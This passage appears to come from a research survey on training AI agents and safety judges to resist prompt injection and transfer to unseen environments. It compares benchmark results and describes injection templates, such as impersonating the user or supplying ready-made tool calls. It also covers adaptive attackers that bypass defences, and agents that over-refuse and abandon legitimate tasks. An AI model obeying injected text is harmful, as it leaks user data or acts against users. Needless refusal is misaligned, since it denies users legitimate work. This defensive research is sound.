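Gu and colleagues took training trajectories from two earlier projects, AgentDoG and HarnessAudit, and generated others by having language models devise new failures. The five test benchmarks, which contain 4,033 trajectories, are not among the named training sources. However, ATBench may be more familiar than the others because its research team overlaps with AgentDoG's. The table gives macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories.

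| | StepGuard | StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | StepSafe, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench, safety part | 65.3 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| ASSEBench, security part | 80.5 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| R-Judge | 84.4 | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| AgentHarm | 87.3 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| ATBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| All trajectories | 73.0 | 76.5 | 77.2 |

StepSafe's lead comes from ASSEBench and ATBench, while StepGuard matches or slightly beats it on R-Judge and AgentHarm. In the same tests, TS-Guard scored 83.7 on the security part of ASSEBench and 82.2 on R-Judge, but only 54.2 on ATBench. A mismatch with whole-trajectory scoring can't explain the low ATBench score, because TS-Guard judged each trajectory step by step in its own format.

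The smaller StepSafe model intervened in time on 72.4% of unsafe trajectories and let 80.0% of safe ones run uninterrupted. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training, were 82.0% and 82.5%. The larger StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of 1,260 unsafe trajectories, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed 10.9%. All of these trajectories were recordings, so the results measure detection and timing but not how a live agent would respond to being stopped or questioned.

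### When the test data look different

A judge can also fail completely outside the dataset it was trained on. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT*, trained judges to label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. With ordinary supervised training, Qwen3-8B reached 90.5% accuracy on AuraGen, a fully synthetic dataset. But a judge trained this way on AuraGen gave almost every case in ASSEBench the same verdict.

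Their own method, also supervised, still worked on the same transfer. It compresses the trajectory into a short series of internal vectors, which a second component reads alongside the original text. Both methods did well when trained on ASSEBench and tested on R-Judge, but Wang, Fang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets, so the result is weak evidence of transfer.

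Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, tested a safety system that keeps learning while an agent works. After each task, the system updates a set of written rules and memories using feedback on what went wrong. It also periodically retrains its judge with a reward that penalises missed dangers more than false alarms. The system learned from a stream of Agent-SafetyBench ("safety") and Agent Security Bench ("security") tasks. The researchers then froze it and tested it on 100 new safety cases and 200 new security cases. Each cell gives the share of unsafe outcomes followed by the share of tasks completed.

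| | New safety cases | New security cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.0% / 52.0% | 89.5% / 2.0% |
| Fixed rules and judge | 17.0% / 73.0% | 20.0% / 2.0% |
| Updated rules, original judge | 23.0% / 67.0% | 0.0% / 86.5% |
| Updated rules, judge retrained halfway through the stream | 23.0% / 68.0% | 0.0% / 88.0% |
| Updated rules, judge retrained on the whole stream | 17.0% / 72.0% | 0.0% / 85.0% |

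On security cases, updating the rules eliminated unsafe outcomes and let the agent finish most of its tasks. It brought no improvement on safety cases, where the rise from 17% to 23% could be chance. This is surprising because the safety cases were a random sample from the same benchmark as the training stream, while the security cases came from four scenarios absent from it.

One likely reason is that attacks in Agent Security Bench resemble each other across scenarios, so a rule learned in one applies in the next, whereas the hazards in Agent-SafetyBench vary more. There was also less improvement to carry over on safety tasks, where updating the rules during the stream lowered unsafe outcomes by only 3.6 points, compared with 14.9 on security tasks.

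Most of this transfer came from the written rules. When Cheng and colleagues tested the retrained judge alone on two outside benchmarks, its results differed little from those before retraining. On ATBench, it caught 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, but passed 88.4% of safe ones, down from 89.6%, for a net gain of eight correct verdicts in 1,000. On R-Judge, the share of unsafe cases it caught rose by about one percentage point.

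### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised training?

Mou and colleagues make the strongest claim for reinforcement learning. They compared supervised training, reinforcement learning, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and report that reinforcement learning alone generalised best. They suggest that supervised training makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives to compare during reinforcement learning. The average entropy of the model's output, their measure of this variety, fell from 0.74 to 0.61 after supervised training.

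StepSafe's results point the other way. The table gives Youden's J over the five outside benchmarks for versions of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | J |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per trajectory | 39.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with step scores compared across the whole task | 34.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with step scores compared at the same history | 41.2 |
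| Supervised only | 46.2 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning at the same history | 51.9 |
| The same, with the self-teaching signal | 53.0 |

In StepSafe's experiment, supervised training alone beat every version of reinforcement learning alone, and combining the two did better than either. The ranking in Mou and colleagues' experiment is therefore not a general rule. The two experiments used different data, models and rewards. StepSafe's supervised stage also taught the judge a detailed list of violations, which is hard to teach by rewarding correct decisions.

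Scoring each step wasn't enough on its own to improve the judge. When the trainers compared step scores across a whole task, the judge did worse than with one score per trajectory. The judge did best when they compared responses to the same history, but the 1.6-point lead over the trajectory-level method is small for a test of this size.

Reinforcement learning may help partly by improving the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. After imitation and balanced GRPO, StepGuard's judge passed safe cases 9.1 percentage points more often than after imitation alone, but it caught unsafe ones 4.7 points less often, so J rose by only 4.4. Gu and colleagues tested this balance more directly with 327 pairs of trajectories, each with one safe and one unsafe trajectory for the same task. The supervised judge got both right in 70.9% of pairs. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this to 68.2%,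 because the judge flagged more of the safe trajectories, but the self-teaching signal raised it to 75.5%.

DRAFT's failure to transfer doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helps judges transfer better than supervised training does. Wang, Fang and colleagues trained no judge with reinforcement learning, and their other supervised method did transfer in the same test. StepGuard's two-source judge, which retained 84% of its gain, was also supervised. On this evidence, adding reinforcement learning to supervised training modestly improves results on outside benchmarks. That doesn't establish better transfer, because a judge that improved equally on familiar and unfamiliar cases would also score higher on those benchmarks.

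## Prompt injection in tool environments not used in training

An agent that refuses when it encounters a prompt injection prevents the harm but abandons the user's legitimate task, as MOSAIC-trained agents often did. To finish the task safely, the agent has to ignore the injected text and use the rest of what it reads.

An agent can't ignore everything in a tool's output. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web page containing an injection also contains the values and buttons the agent needs. Some instructions in tool outputs are also legitimate. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, gives the example of a message that asks for a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. The agent therefore has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and in a new environment both legitimate and injected instructions look different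 from those in training.

In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), attacks on an untrained Qwen3.5-9B agent achieved the attacker's goal in 41.3% of trajectories. In just over half of those, the agent also completed the user's task.

### How ToolHazard generates environments and attacks

AgentDojo has only four hand-built domains, which is too few to train on some and learn much from testing on the others. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, a later project from the group behind TS-Guard, had language models write the environments instead:

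1. A model reads an example task from an existing tool-use dataset and infers what kind of system it belongs to, such as a hospital's patient records. It lists the system's data, rules and operations, then writes them as a working Python program whose functions are the agent's tools.
2. A second model calls the tools with valid and invalid inputs, and a third checks the results against the code and the rules. Environments that fail too many checks are discarded.
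3. A model fills the environment with data and writes a long task for the user to request.
4. To find places for an injection, a model looks for free-text fields that one tool can write to and another can read. It keeps those that an agent actually reads while doing the task, and prefers the ones read earliest.
5. An attacker model invents an unwanted action, wraps it in one of six templates, and appends it to the chosen field.
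6. A model splits the user's task and the attacker's task into conditions and writes code to test each one against the final state of the environment.

In one example, a patient's medical history mentions a penicillin allergy, followed by an instruction written as if from the user. The instruction is for the agent to add a paediatric surgery department to the hospital system before doing anything else.

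Each environment costs about $0.59 to generate and each attack about $0.05. Three computer science students reviewed the test set, and their judgement agreed with the automatic checks on more than 95% of sampled trajectories. But the checks examine only the final state, so they can't detect an attack that makes the agent reveal private data in its answer without changing anything. They also give partial credit, so "attack success" here means the average share of the attacker's conditions that were met.

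### The 60 training and 28 test environments

The generator produced 191 usable environments, which Mou and colleagues divided into 140 candidates for training and 51 for testing. After they removed environments without a reachable place for an injection, 60 training environments and 28 test environments remained. The test set has 512 tools and 87 tasks of about 16 steps each.

An e-commerce product review system appears by name in both the training and test lists, so the two sets are not completely "disjoint". They still differ substantially in subject. Judging by their names, about two thirds of the test environments deal with health or fitness, compared with about a tenth of the training environments, which are mostly business databases and web platforms.

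Training and testing use the same six attack templates, which set the wording around the attacker's goal. For example, the attacker impersonates the user in one, provides a ready-made tool call in another, and in a third claims that the task will count as a failure unless the agent also does what the attacker wants. The tools, data, user tasks and attacker's goals differ between the two sets. In a side experiment that withheld three templates from training, attack success on those three fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, though training without any injections was enough to lower it to 28.8%.

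### Rewarding the task and penalising obedience to the injection

Five tasks in each of the 60 environments, each attacked with six templates, gave 1,800 candidate samples, of which 1,040 were usable. Mou and colleagues used 711 for supervised training and 329 for reinforcement learning. In the supervised stage, the agent imitates successful trajectories from clean environments, so it sees no injections. In the second stage, it acts in poisoned environments and GRPO compares eight attempts at each task, using the reward

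$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - R_{\text{injected}}(\tau) .$$

Both terms come from the automatic checks on the final state, so this is a trajectory-level reward.

Two other studies, CoER and ARLAS, reward the same outcomes differently. ARLAS comes from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker tries to make a web agent leak the user's private information. Both also give their reward only at the end of the trajectory. The table assumes that each task is either fully completed or not completed at all.

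| Outcome | ToolHazard | ARLAS | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, ignores the injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does neither | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Completes the task and obeys the injection | 0 | −1 (the leak ends the trajectory) | −1 |
| Only obeys the injection | −1 | −1 | −1 |

None of these rewards makes refusal the best policy. ToolHazard's reward, like the simple leak penalty described earlier, gives an agent that obeys the injection and finishes the task the same score as one that does nothing. CoER's reward distinguishes the two by scoring any successful attack as the worst outcome. ARLAS has a different problem, because an agent that will fail the task anyway loses no further reward by leaking data.

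### What each stage of training changed

Each cell gives the attack success rate and then task completion, both in percent. The third version appears only as "SFT+RL" in the main results, but an appendix labels the same kind of baseline as trained in clean environments.

| | Qwen3-4B, 28 test environments | Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | Qwen3-8B, 28 test environments | Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
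| Untrained | 25.1 / 38.2 | 14.2 / 30.0 | 36.1 / 67.6 | 29.2 / 43.1 |
| Supervised only | 29.9 / 67.3 | 14.7 / 37.9 | 22.5 / 74.2 | 27.8 / 45.8 |
| Supervised, then RL without injections | 32.4 / 68.9 | 13.1 / 40.1 | 19.3 / 73.9 | 27.1 / 46.5 |
| Supervised, then RL with injections | 22.8 / 70.7 | 7.2 / 41.7 | 18.1 / 75.9 | 18.3 / 52.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, training with injections lowered attack success in the new environments from 36.1% to 18.1%. Training without injections lowered it nearly as much, by 16.8 points. The 1.2-point difference could easily be chance with about 500 attacked trajectories.

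Training Qwen3-4B without injections raised its task completion from 38.2% to 68.9%, but also raised attack success from 25.1% to 32.4%, probably because an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more of the attacker's. Adding injections to the training reduced attack success to 22.8%, which is 9.6 points below the version trained without them but only 2.3 points below the untrained model. The average reward on these tests is task completion minus attack success, and it rose from 13.1 points for the untrained model to 47.9 for the model trained with injections. Nearly all of that rise came from better task completion, so a developer watching only the reward could mistake it for better resistance to injections.

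Including injections in the training data made a clearer difference on AgentDojo, whose tools were written by people. Training without injections barely changed attack success there, while adding them lowered it by a further 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.7 for Qwen3-8B. This is better evidence that the agents learned something about injections that works with unfamiliar tools. But the wording may still have been familiar, because one of AgentDojo's standard attacks impersonates the user and presents the attacker's goal as something to do first, as one of the training templates does.

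Mou and colleagues don't report attack success in the 60 training environments, so the transfer gap can't be calculated. However, the gain on AgentDojo can be compared with the gain on their own test set. For Qwen3-8B, the AgentDojo gain was 60% as large. For Qwen3-4B it was three times as large, mostly because the model gained so little on their own test set.

Attack success can also differ between environments for reasons unrelated to training. In other experiments on ToolHazard, attacks succeeded more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured formats such as JSON, and more often when the injection was in the last field of the result. An agent moved to a system with free-text outputs could therefore look less safe even if it had retained everything it learned.

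### An early attempt to cover users and tools together

Sha and colleagues (July 2025) trained agents against malicious users and malicious tool outputs under a single set of rules. They used a DeepSeek model to generate 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, and labelled requests and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive. In their sandbox, the agent pauses its text generation at each tool call while software runs the function and returns the result. If the agent asks the user for confirmation, the sandbox returns "yes" or "no" at random.

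| Situation | Behaviour that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Harmless request and a trustworthy tool | Makes a valid call without asking |
| Malicious request | Makes no call and clearly refuses |
| Sensitive request | Asks the user, then follows the answer |
| Tool output containing a hostile instruction | Asks the user, then follows the answer |

The reward is 1 if the agent does this and formats its response correctly, and 0 otherwise. The paper describes the reward as computed for each step, but in practice it works like a trajectory-level reward because the rules apply to a whole response, such as whether it contains a tool call anywhere and whether the final reply refuses.

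For hostile tool outputs, this reward has two weaknesses that ToolHazard's reward avoids. It gives no credit for finishing the user's original task, and by the published formula, when the simulated user answers "yes", the agent gets the reward only if it carries out the sensitive action. The email assistant would learn to ask before forwarding the contracts, but a busy user who approved the request without reading it would still leak them.

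### Strong results on their own tests, weaker ones elsewhere

The table gives failure rates in percent for three versions of each model: untrained, trained only on user requests, and trained on both requests and tool outputs. The figures for the first three tests are 100 minus the published scores.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Own test, malicious requests | 99.1 → 0.8 → 0.1 | 94.4 → 2.7 → 0.8 |
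| Agent-SafetyBench | 84.7 → 30.1 → 49.9 | 68.1 → 11.2 → 56.5 |
| Own test, malicious tools | 100 → 55.2 → 7.5 | 100 → 89.1 → 5.4 |
| InjecAgent | 36.8 → 26.7 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 51.4 → 3.0 |
| InjecAgent, stronger wording | 54.2 → 32.8 → 17.6 | 43.6 → 34.2 → 1.2 |

It is unclear which benchmark the second row refers to, because Sha and colleagues call it Agent SafetyBench but cite the paper that introduced Agent Security Bench.

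For the jointly trained agents, the transfer gap on user requests is 49.8 points for the smaller model, which retained 35% of the gain from its own test, and 55.7 points for the larger one, which retained 12%. These figures are rough because the tests differ in content and scoring, but near-perfect results on requests from the same generator clearly didn't predict the results elsewhere.

For tool outputs, the gap on the basic version of InjecAgent is 20.8 points for the smaller model and −2.4 points for the larger one. Training prevented 76% of the larger model's failures on InjecAgent but only 23% of the smaller model's. MOSAIC's injection results also differed by model.

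Training on one kind of threat sometimes made the larger model worse at handling the other. Training on user requests alone raised its failure rate on InjecAgent from 12.4% to 51.4%, much as imitation training did in the RUBAS study. Adding tool outputs to the training fixed this but raised failures on Agent-SafetyBench from 11.2% to 56.5%. Sha and colleagues' own malicious-request test did not show this conflict.

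Ordinary tool use followed the same pattern. The larger model's score on the paper's own utility test rose from 75.0% to 94.6%, while its accuracy on BFCL fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. The smaller model lost only 4 points on BFCL but about 20 on BFCL-Live, a version of the same benchmark. The claim that safety training preserved usefulness therefore doesn't hold well outside the paper's test.

### What later training methods added

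Later studies reward agents for finishing the user's task under attack, and several also train the attacker. ARLAS trained its web agent against successive versions of a learned attacker, then tested it on new tasks in the same browser environment. Against the strongest attacker, attack success on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agent fell from 55% to 37%, and task completion rose from 15% to 33%. ARLAS also lowered attack success on AgentDojo without further training.

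Hashmi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated web, where one model predicts the next page and another judges whether the agent succeeded. The agent trained first on ordinary tasks and then on tasks with injections. Its completion rate under attack rose from 48.1% to 57.5%, but two thirds of that gain came before it had seen any injection. Training on ordinary tasks also improved performance in a real browser, where the share of forms submitted correctly rose from 25.6% to 44.4%. They didn't run the injection-trained agent in the browser, so they haven't shown that resistance to injection transfers there.

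Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring a transfer gap. Their method, CoER, first trains the agent by reinforcement learning against a learned attacker, then trains it to imitate stronger models that completed tasks safely under similar attacks. The main test uses new tasks in the same seven domains as training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
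|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the training domains | 41.3 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| AgentLAB | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| InjecAgent | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, stronger wording | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |

On AgentLAB, the final agent retained 57% of its gain, with a transfer gap of 13.9 points. The loss comes from the imitation stage, which cut attack success by 25.6 points in the training domains but only 1.7 on AgentLAB. Reinforcement learning produced a larger gain on AgentLAB than in the training domains.

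New tools are probably not the main reason for this difference. The imitation stage worked well on InjecAgent, which has its own tools and fixed injections, whereas AgentLAB reuses some existing environments. GPT-5.4 generated AgentLAB's attacks and adapted them to the agent's behaviour, while the attacker in the main test came from the same training run as the attackers used to collect the imitation data.

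## Prompt injections of a kind not used in training

As CoER's weaker result on AgentLAB suggests, an agent that resists familiar injections may still fall for others. Injection tests differ a great deal in how far the attacks depart from the training attacks:

- New wording. The agent meets a familiar type of injection with different text or a different goal.
- New type. The training data contained no injections of this type. ToolHazard's side experiment with three withheld templates was a test of this sort.
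- Adaptive attack. The attacker optimises the injection against the particular trained model, using its responses as a guide.

### Why a fixed list says little about an adaptive attacker

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that injection $x$ works on the trained agent. A test with a fixed list, drawn from some distribution $D$, estimates an average, while an adaptive attacker looks for the highest value among all the injections $S$ that they can write:

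$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[q(x)] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_{x \in S}\; q(x) .$$

Suppose ten out of 1,000 possible injections always work and the rest never do. Testing a random sample gives a success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten succeeds every time. Training tends to widen this difference because it lowers the success rate $q$ mainly for attacks that resemble the training attacks, and the attacker can look for different ones. A high success rate on the tested injections is still informative, since an adaptive attacker could use those same injections.

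In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

More attempts give an attacker a better chance of success, even if the attacker doesn't adapt them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. A stranger can easily send the email assistant 100 messages.

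### Training an agent to act as if the injection were absent

*RAISED* uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. There is no reward and no label for harm. The frozen copy first writes small tool-use environments and solves the tasks in them. It then writes injections for some of the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request. The student, which is the copy being trained, reads either the clean history or the injected one. In both cases, it learns to reproduce the probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each next token on the clean history:

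$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i \in \{h_i,\ \tilde h_i\} .$$

Here $q_i$ is the frozen copy's distribution at position $i$ of trajectory $\tau$, $h_i$ is the clean history, $\tilde h_i$ is the same history with injections, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the target. For the email assistant, the frozen copy would draft the reply to the accountant after reading an inbox without the hidden instruction, and the student would learn to write the same reply when the inbox contains it.

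Each model trained on 10,000 of its own trajectories, half of which contained injections. None of the training attacks came from the test benchmarks, so the wording, goals and tools in the test attacks were new to the models. But both the training and test attacks place fixed text in a tool's output, so this is closer to a test of new wording than of new types of injection.

The table gives, in percent, the attack success rate with one attack per test case, then the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. These rates reflect training alone. SecAlign++ is an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answering the user's instruction over answering the injected one.

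| | Untrained | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5 / 84.5 | 1.1 / 77.3 | 1.0 / 83.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4 / 61.7 | 1.0 / 45.6 | 1.6 / 60.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 11.7 / 48.5 | 4.0 / 50.2 | 0.5 / 50.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 17.6 / 25.0 | 7.8 / 22.2 | 1.9 / 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8 / 88.7 | 1.9 / 88.7 | 0.9 / 87.3 |
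| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 4.2 / 66.7 | 1.5 / 70.0 | 0.1 / 68.3 |

SecAlign++'s training data had no tool calls, only single instructions with some accompanying text, yet training on it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.1%. Resistance to fixed injections can evidently transfer to tools even when training included none.

The type of training attack made little difference to attack success either. In one comparison on Gemma, *RAISED* replaced the self-written attacks with unrelated instructions from a public dataset, and attack success on AgentDojo was 1.1% instead of 1.0%. Across five combinations of data and training objective, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.8% on AgentDojo and between 1.5% and 2.3% on AgentDyn. But the share of benign AgentDyn tasks completed ranged from 17.5%, with ordinary imitation of the public data, to 60.0% with the full method.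 The fixed attacks in these benchmarks are now too easy to show which training gives more resistance, but the benchmarks can still show how much the training reduces benign task completion.

Some of that loss comes from agents that stop trusting tool outputs. In seven benign tasks, Gemma had to act on guidance from a tool, such as reading a confirmation code or retrying with a corrected record. The untrained and self-distilled models completed all seven, the SecAlign++ model completed three, and the imitation-trained model completed none. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is. Self-distillation probably avoids the problem because the frozen copy follows legitimate guidance and the student learns to do the same. The student also copies the frozen copy's mistakes, so this method can't make an agent more cautious when there is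 no injection.

The 1.0% may overstate Gemma's resistance. On 72 pairs of clean and injected AgentDojo histories, the trained model began the attacker's tool call in 12.5% of cases and the untrained model in 62.5%. But the untrained model's rate was also well above its benchmark figure, so these cases were probably harder than average, and beginning the call doesn't always achieve the attacker's goal.

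The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that learns by trial and error, but for most models and defences its reward stayed at zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness and call adaptive attacks an open question.

### Matching outputs or matching internal states

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did get an adaptive attacker to work in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They compared two ways of making a model treat a prompt with an injection like the same prompt without one.

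Consistency training on outputs, which they call BCT, has the model imitate the untrained model's answer to the clean prompt, including its written reasoning. *RAISED* is a relative of this method, but it matches the probabilities of all likely tokens instead of a single written answer. Activation consistency training, or ACT, doesn't use an answer. It matches hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer:

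$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers, $\theta_0$ is the untrained model, and $t$ covers the last tokens that the two prompts share. There are usually about six of these, all formatting tokens just before the model starts to answer.

BCT and ACT both used the same training set of 500 prompts with injections, which were of two types, and 500 harmless prompts. Two of the three fixed benchmarks mix those types with others. The third, SEP, was not used in training, and on it the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 73.9% to 4.0% with BCT and 2.7% with ACT. None of the tests involves an agent or tools.

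For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each version of each model. Each attacker trained on 100 examples from AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions, and then attacked those and 108 new ones, with eight attempts at each. An attack succeeds if the answer begins with a set word, which is much easier to cause than a data leak by an agent. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent for the untrained model, BCT and ACT, with no external filter.

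| | Fixed attacks, one attempt | Adaptive, new examples | Adaptive, examples the attacker had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 100 / 80.6 / 63.0 | 100 / 92.0 / 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 / 2.5 / 0.7 | 96.3 / 94.4 / 59.3 | 98.0 / 95.0 / 65.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9 / 3.1 / 2.0 | 100 / 98.1 / 96.3 | 100 / 100 / 99.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 / 17.8 / 34.2 | 90.9 / 42.6 / 49.5 | 94.0 / 42.4 / 50.2 |
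| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 / 27.6 / 39.3 | 100 / 57.4 / 37.0 | 100 / 52.0 / 32.0 |

Extra attempts explain little of the rise. At a success rate of 0.7% per attempt, eight attempts could break at most 5.6% of the examples for Qwen3-8B with ACT, but the adaptive attacker broke 59.3%. With BCT, the limit would be 20%, but the attacker broke 94.4%.

The attacker did about as well on new examples as on the ones it had practised on. The largest difference was 11.4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, and on GPT-OSS-20B it did slightly better on the new examples. So the attacker had learned a weakness of the model rather than memorising what worked on particular prompts. Someone who practises on their own copy of an email assistant could expect similar success on a stranger's inbox.

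The fixed tests also gave the wrong ranking. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked better than ACT under fixed attacks and worse under adaptive ones. Among the five models trained with ACT, the three on which fixed attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time had the highest success rates under adaptive attacks. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, and the attackers may have differed in strength. Against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the trained attacker did no better with eight attempts (37.0%) than the average fixed attack did with one (39.3%), so a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

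ACT outperforms BCT on some models, but by less than it appears to. On Gemma the difference is negligible, and elsewhere in the paper both methods have an adaptive rate of 100% on the new examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, the BCT model did the user's task without obeying the injection in at least one of eight attempts for 68.5% of new examples, compared with 39.8% for the ACT model. BCT's better result on Phi-4 is weak evidence for the method, because the model's accuracy on one benchmark's clean tasks dropped from 69.6% to 6.7%.

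ACT did far better against jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request. An adaptive attacker with up to 40 attempts succeeded on 0% of harmful requests with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, 1% with GPT-OSS-20B, 14% with Qwen3-1.7B and 33% with Gemma. One likely reason is that a jailbreak without its disguise is an openly harmful request that the model already refuses, so training only has to extend that refusal, as in ReDiR. Removing a prompt injection instead leaves a normal task, which the model has to carry on with while ignoring the injected text.

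### Training models to rank instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank developers' messages, which outrank users' messages, which outrank tool outputs. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents this ranking as a defence against both harmful requests and injections. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it with sets of acceptable responses. Starting from all responses, $\mathcal{B}_0$, each source $i$ narrows the set to those that meet its constraints $\mathcal{C}_i$, unless none would be left:

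$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Taken literally, this rule doesn't protect the email assistant. The assistant can forward the contracts and still answer the accountant, so the hidden instruction doesn't conflict with the request, and under the rule the assistant should follow both. The rule stops the leak only if a higher-ranking message forbids it, for example by telling the assistant not to send files outside the company. A trained model may well be more suspicious than the rule requires.

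Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing valid JSON, and a program scored each response. During training, an attacker model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. The training therefore included adaptive attacks, which *RAISED* and ACT did not use.

After training, the model resisted more attacks from three collections held out of training. Its failure rate under adaptive attack by human testers fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. The number of attempts isn't reported, so these rates can't be compared with those above, but both are for the same model, so the improvement came from training. The model also reached the maximum score on an internal test of fixed injections against agents. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

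### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models resist prompt injections and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany each release. VentureBeat gives the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from February 2026, which separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards around it. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the two competing models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The security firm Gray Swan made both the older and the newer benchmark in the table, but rates from the two aren't comparable.

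| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | Not separated |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Off |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | Off |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | On |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Not separated |
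| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Not separated |
| Muse Spark, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Not separated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Not separated |

Opus 4.6's resistance depended heavily on the environment. It withstood every attack while coding, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in more than three quarters of cases. The safeguards, which work outside the model as a safety judge does, prevented only about a quarter of those successes.

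The success rate for one attempt doesn't predict the rate for many. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the actual rate was 63%. Some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will do better than the average.

Opus 5 clearly outperforms Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from training or whether the attacks were new to the model. That second question can't be answered without knowing which injections Anthropic trained it on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

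## Longer tasks and longer histories

Repetition helps an attacker who can send many injections, but it also adds risk when nobody is attacking. An email assistant that handles 50 messages has more chances to send a file to the wrong person than one that handles a single message. The agents described so far mostly worked on short tasks. The clinical agent had ten turns, for example, and the test of the tool-permission agent covered only five. Users may run similar agents for hundreds of steps.

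### How small risks add up

If each step has an independent probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful step in $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 50, this is about 39%. With $p$ = 0.1%, it is about 5%. Keeping it at 5% over 500 steps requires a $p$ of about 0.01%.

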